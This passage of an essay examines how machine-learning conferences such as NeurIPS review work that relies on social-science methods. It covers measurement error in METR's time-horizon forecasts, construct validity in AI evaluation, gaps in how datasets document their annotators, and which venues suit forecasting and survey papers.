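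A machine-learning reviewer can check how the authors ran the models, but a social scientist would ask more about the participants: who they were, whether they already knew the software, and how the study handled the timings of those who gave up.

If every task really takes people half as long as recorded, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the time it takes for the horizon to double is unaffected. An error that is proportionally larger for longer tasks does change the doubling time. Suppose the recorded time is the true time raised to the power 1.2, perhaps because the people timed on long tasks were less suited to them. The logarithm of the horizon then grows 20% too fast, and a true doubling time of six months looks like five. After three years, the forecast would be more than double the true horizon.

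The survey of AI researchers also aims to predict AI progress, but the acceptance of METR's paper is weak evidence that the survey would be accepted too. NeurIPS accepted METR's paper as a measurement of existing systems, which the survey is not. Using METR's paper as a forecast requires assuming that the trend will continue.

### Measurement and annotators

Machine-learning researchers use social-science methods more often than they may realise. When they ask people to label images, rate a chatbot's answers or compete with a model, they are running a study with human participants.

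*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and Pangakis, 2024) argues that testing AI is much like measuring concepts like democracy or intelligence. Social scientists distinguish four levels in this kind of measurement. The table applies them to an invented study of whether a chatbot gives harmful health advice.

| Level | In the invented study |
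|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by "harmful advice" |
| Systematised concept | An explicit definition, such as advice that would lead a typical patient to delay urgent treatment |
| Measurement instrument | The questions put to the chatbot, and the instructions for the doctors who rate its answers |
| Individual measurements | One doctor's rating of one answer |

According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the first level to the third. In the example, they might ask doctors to rate "harm" from 1 to 5 without defining it. One doctor might think of delayed treatment and another of needless worry, so the average of their ratings would measure neither. Social scientists use the term "construct validity" for whether an instrument measures the concept it is supposed to measure.

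The longer version, a position paper by Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), argues that separating the levels would let people with different expertise join the debate about what to measure. Separating them could also make reviewing easier, because a computer scientist could check whether the ratings support the numbers and a doctor could object to the definition without having to follow the statistics.

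Some tests need less of this. If a program predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within a month, the outcome is in the records, and nobody has to define it from scratch. Wallach and colleagues also do not count how many published evaluations fail. Even so, they make a good case that social-science methods matter to mainstream work at these conferences. A shortage of reviewers trained in those methods would affect ordinary papers about language models as well.

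#### How well researchers document their labels

In her bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Annotation Practices in Societally Impactful Machine Learning Applications* (2025), Lupșa checked how well researchers describe the people who label their data. She and her fellow students took 71 of the most cited NeurIPS papers from the last two, five and fifteen years. They found 351 datasets in these papers and examined the 20 most important for each period, weighting each dataset by the citations of the papers that used it.

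Two-thirds of the datasets had only human labels, and another 11% had labels from both people and machines. Most came with a description of their contents, but the labelling process was much less clear. The shares of datasets missing details about labelling, where those details were relevant, were as follows:

| Missing information | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Whether the annotators received training | 48% |
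| How far annotators agreed with one another | 43% |
| Whether anyone screened the annotators beforehand | 41% |
| Why the researchers chose these annotators | 39% |
| How many had to agree before a label counted | 35% |

The most worrying figure is that more than two-fifths of these datasets had no measure of agreement between annotators, let alone one that allows for chance. Annotators, like the two NeurIPS committees, can agree often by chance. If two annotators independently and at random mark 90% of a chatbot's answers as harmless, they will agree on about 82% of the answers.

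Training looks less neglected when written instructions are counted, since 20 of the 28 datasets that didn't mention training came with instructions for the annotators. The share of datasets that were not public fell from 45% in the fifteen-year period to 10% in the two-year period, but the reporting of training and agreement improved little.

The labels may be good despite the missing details, since researchers may have trained their annotators without mentioning it. Many of the datasets first appeared elsewhere, and in those cases NeurIPS reviewers approved papers that used the datasets rather than the datasets themselves. The most cited papers are also not typical. Still, a survey methodologist would expect a paper to include nearly all of this information, and reviewers evidently did not insist on it for some of the most important datasets in the field.

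Lupșa also read the 49 papers in her sample from 2020 or later. Of these, 55% discussed how their data was labeled, and another 37% briefly described the data's contents. Most considered their work's effects on society, but often without mentioning the data as a possible cause.

### Authors who blame their reviewers

The evidence that sound work from outside machine learning gets rejected comes mostly from its authors. Jeff Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, wrote a blog post after a conference rejected one of his papers. He thinks most reviewers and editors misunderstand the importance of falsification, which means trying to show that a claim is wrong, and so judge research that challenges existing work by the wrong criterion. For instance, an experiment might show that a neural network doesn't recognise objects the way people do. A psychologist would consider that a result,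 but a machine-learning reviewer might ask for a better network.

This account comes from someone with a reason to be annoyed, and a reader of the post can't tell whether the rejected paper was sound. His explanation is plausible, because machine-learning authors often justify their work by better performance, but it can't be complete. AAAI accepted Zeng and colleagues' critique of transformers, and ICLR accepted the critique of language-model forecasters. NeurIPS now also has a contribution type for negative results.

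Authors also complain that reviewers in other fields don't know machine learning. On SciRev's *Popularity scores* (2026), a page where researchers rate journals, an anonymous author describes a rejection by a journal on computing in neuroscience. The author thinks the main reason was that the reviewers "seemed to have zero knowledge about machine learning topics". If the authors who complain are right, anyone who takes a method into another field may meet reviewers who don't know it. But authors whose papers are rejected can also blame the reviewers' lack of knowledge instead of the paper.

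### Why the cases give no rate

Mistaken acceptances are easier to identify than mistaken rejections. Anyone can read a flawed paper that a conference accepted and repeat the test, as Zeng and colleagues did. A sound paper that was rejected may never appear under the conference's name, and someone would have to show that it deserved better. The cases therefore provide much stronger evidence that conferences accept weak work than that they reject sound work, but they don't show which happens more often.

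Suppose a conference receives 100 outside papers, half of them sound, and accepts 10 sound ones and 10 unsound ones. A critic who studied only the accepted papers would find the 10 unsound ones but miss the larger problem, which is that the conference rejected 40 sound papers. If the conference had instead received 10 sound papers and 50 unsound ones and accepted the same 20, it would have rejected no sound papers, but the critic would see the same published record.

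It is also hard to know how many of the mistakes were due to reviewers' backgrounds. Reviewers miss many errors in mainstream papers too, even in their own subjects. The time-series cases are stronger evidence than most that backgrounds matter, because simple comparisons and seasonality are among the first things a forecaster checks. But one NeurIPS reviewer did raise seasonality, and a specialist short of time might have missed it.

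### Whether such papers belong elsewhere

Some people would conclude that forecasting and survey papers should go to journals in those fields. The reviewers there know what to ask, authors can revise over several rounds, and readers can use the result. An author with a better way to combine experts' estimates would probably gain more from a forecasting journal than from four NeurIPS reviewers who have never done this. The conference would also avoid giving its credential to work its reviewers can't check.

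Having forecasting specialists publish elsewhere would be a better solution if machine-learning researchers stopped publishing forecasting papers at their own conferences, but they have no reason to. Machine-learning researchers wrote the transformer papers. If everyone trained in forecasting published elsewhere, the conferences would still receive such papers, and fewer people there would notice the missing comparison. Zeng and colleagues published their correction at one of the conferences that had accepted the models, where the people who built them were likely to see it.

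Each paper may be better off in a specialist journal. But conferences mostly choose reviewers by where they have published, so the advice would also make it harder to recruit forecasters to review later papers.

The best venue probably depends on whose beliefs the result should change. A new way to correct for non-response matters mainly to survey methodologists. A finding that a popular test of AI is misleading matters mainly to the people who use the test, and they read NeurIPS papers. The survey of AI researchers falls in between, because it applies survey methods to the machine-learning field. It might benefit from having a journal check the sampling before the results are presented at NeurIPS. The conference's journal track offers roughly this arrangement, but in 2026 it included no papers from survey research journals.
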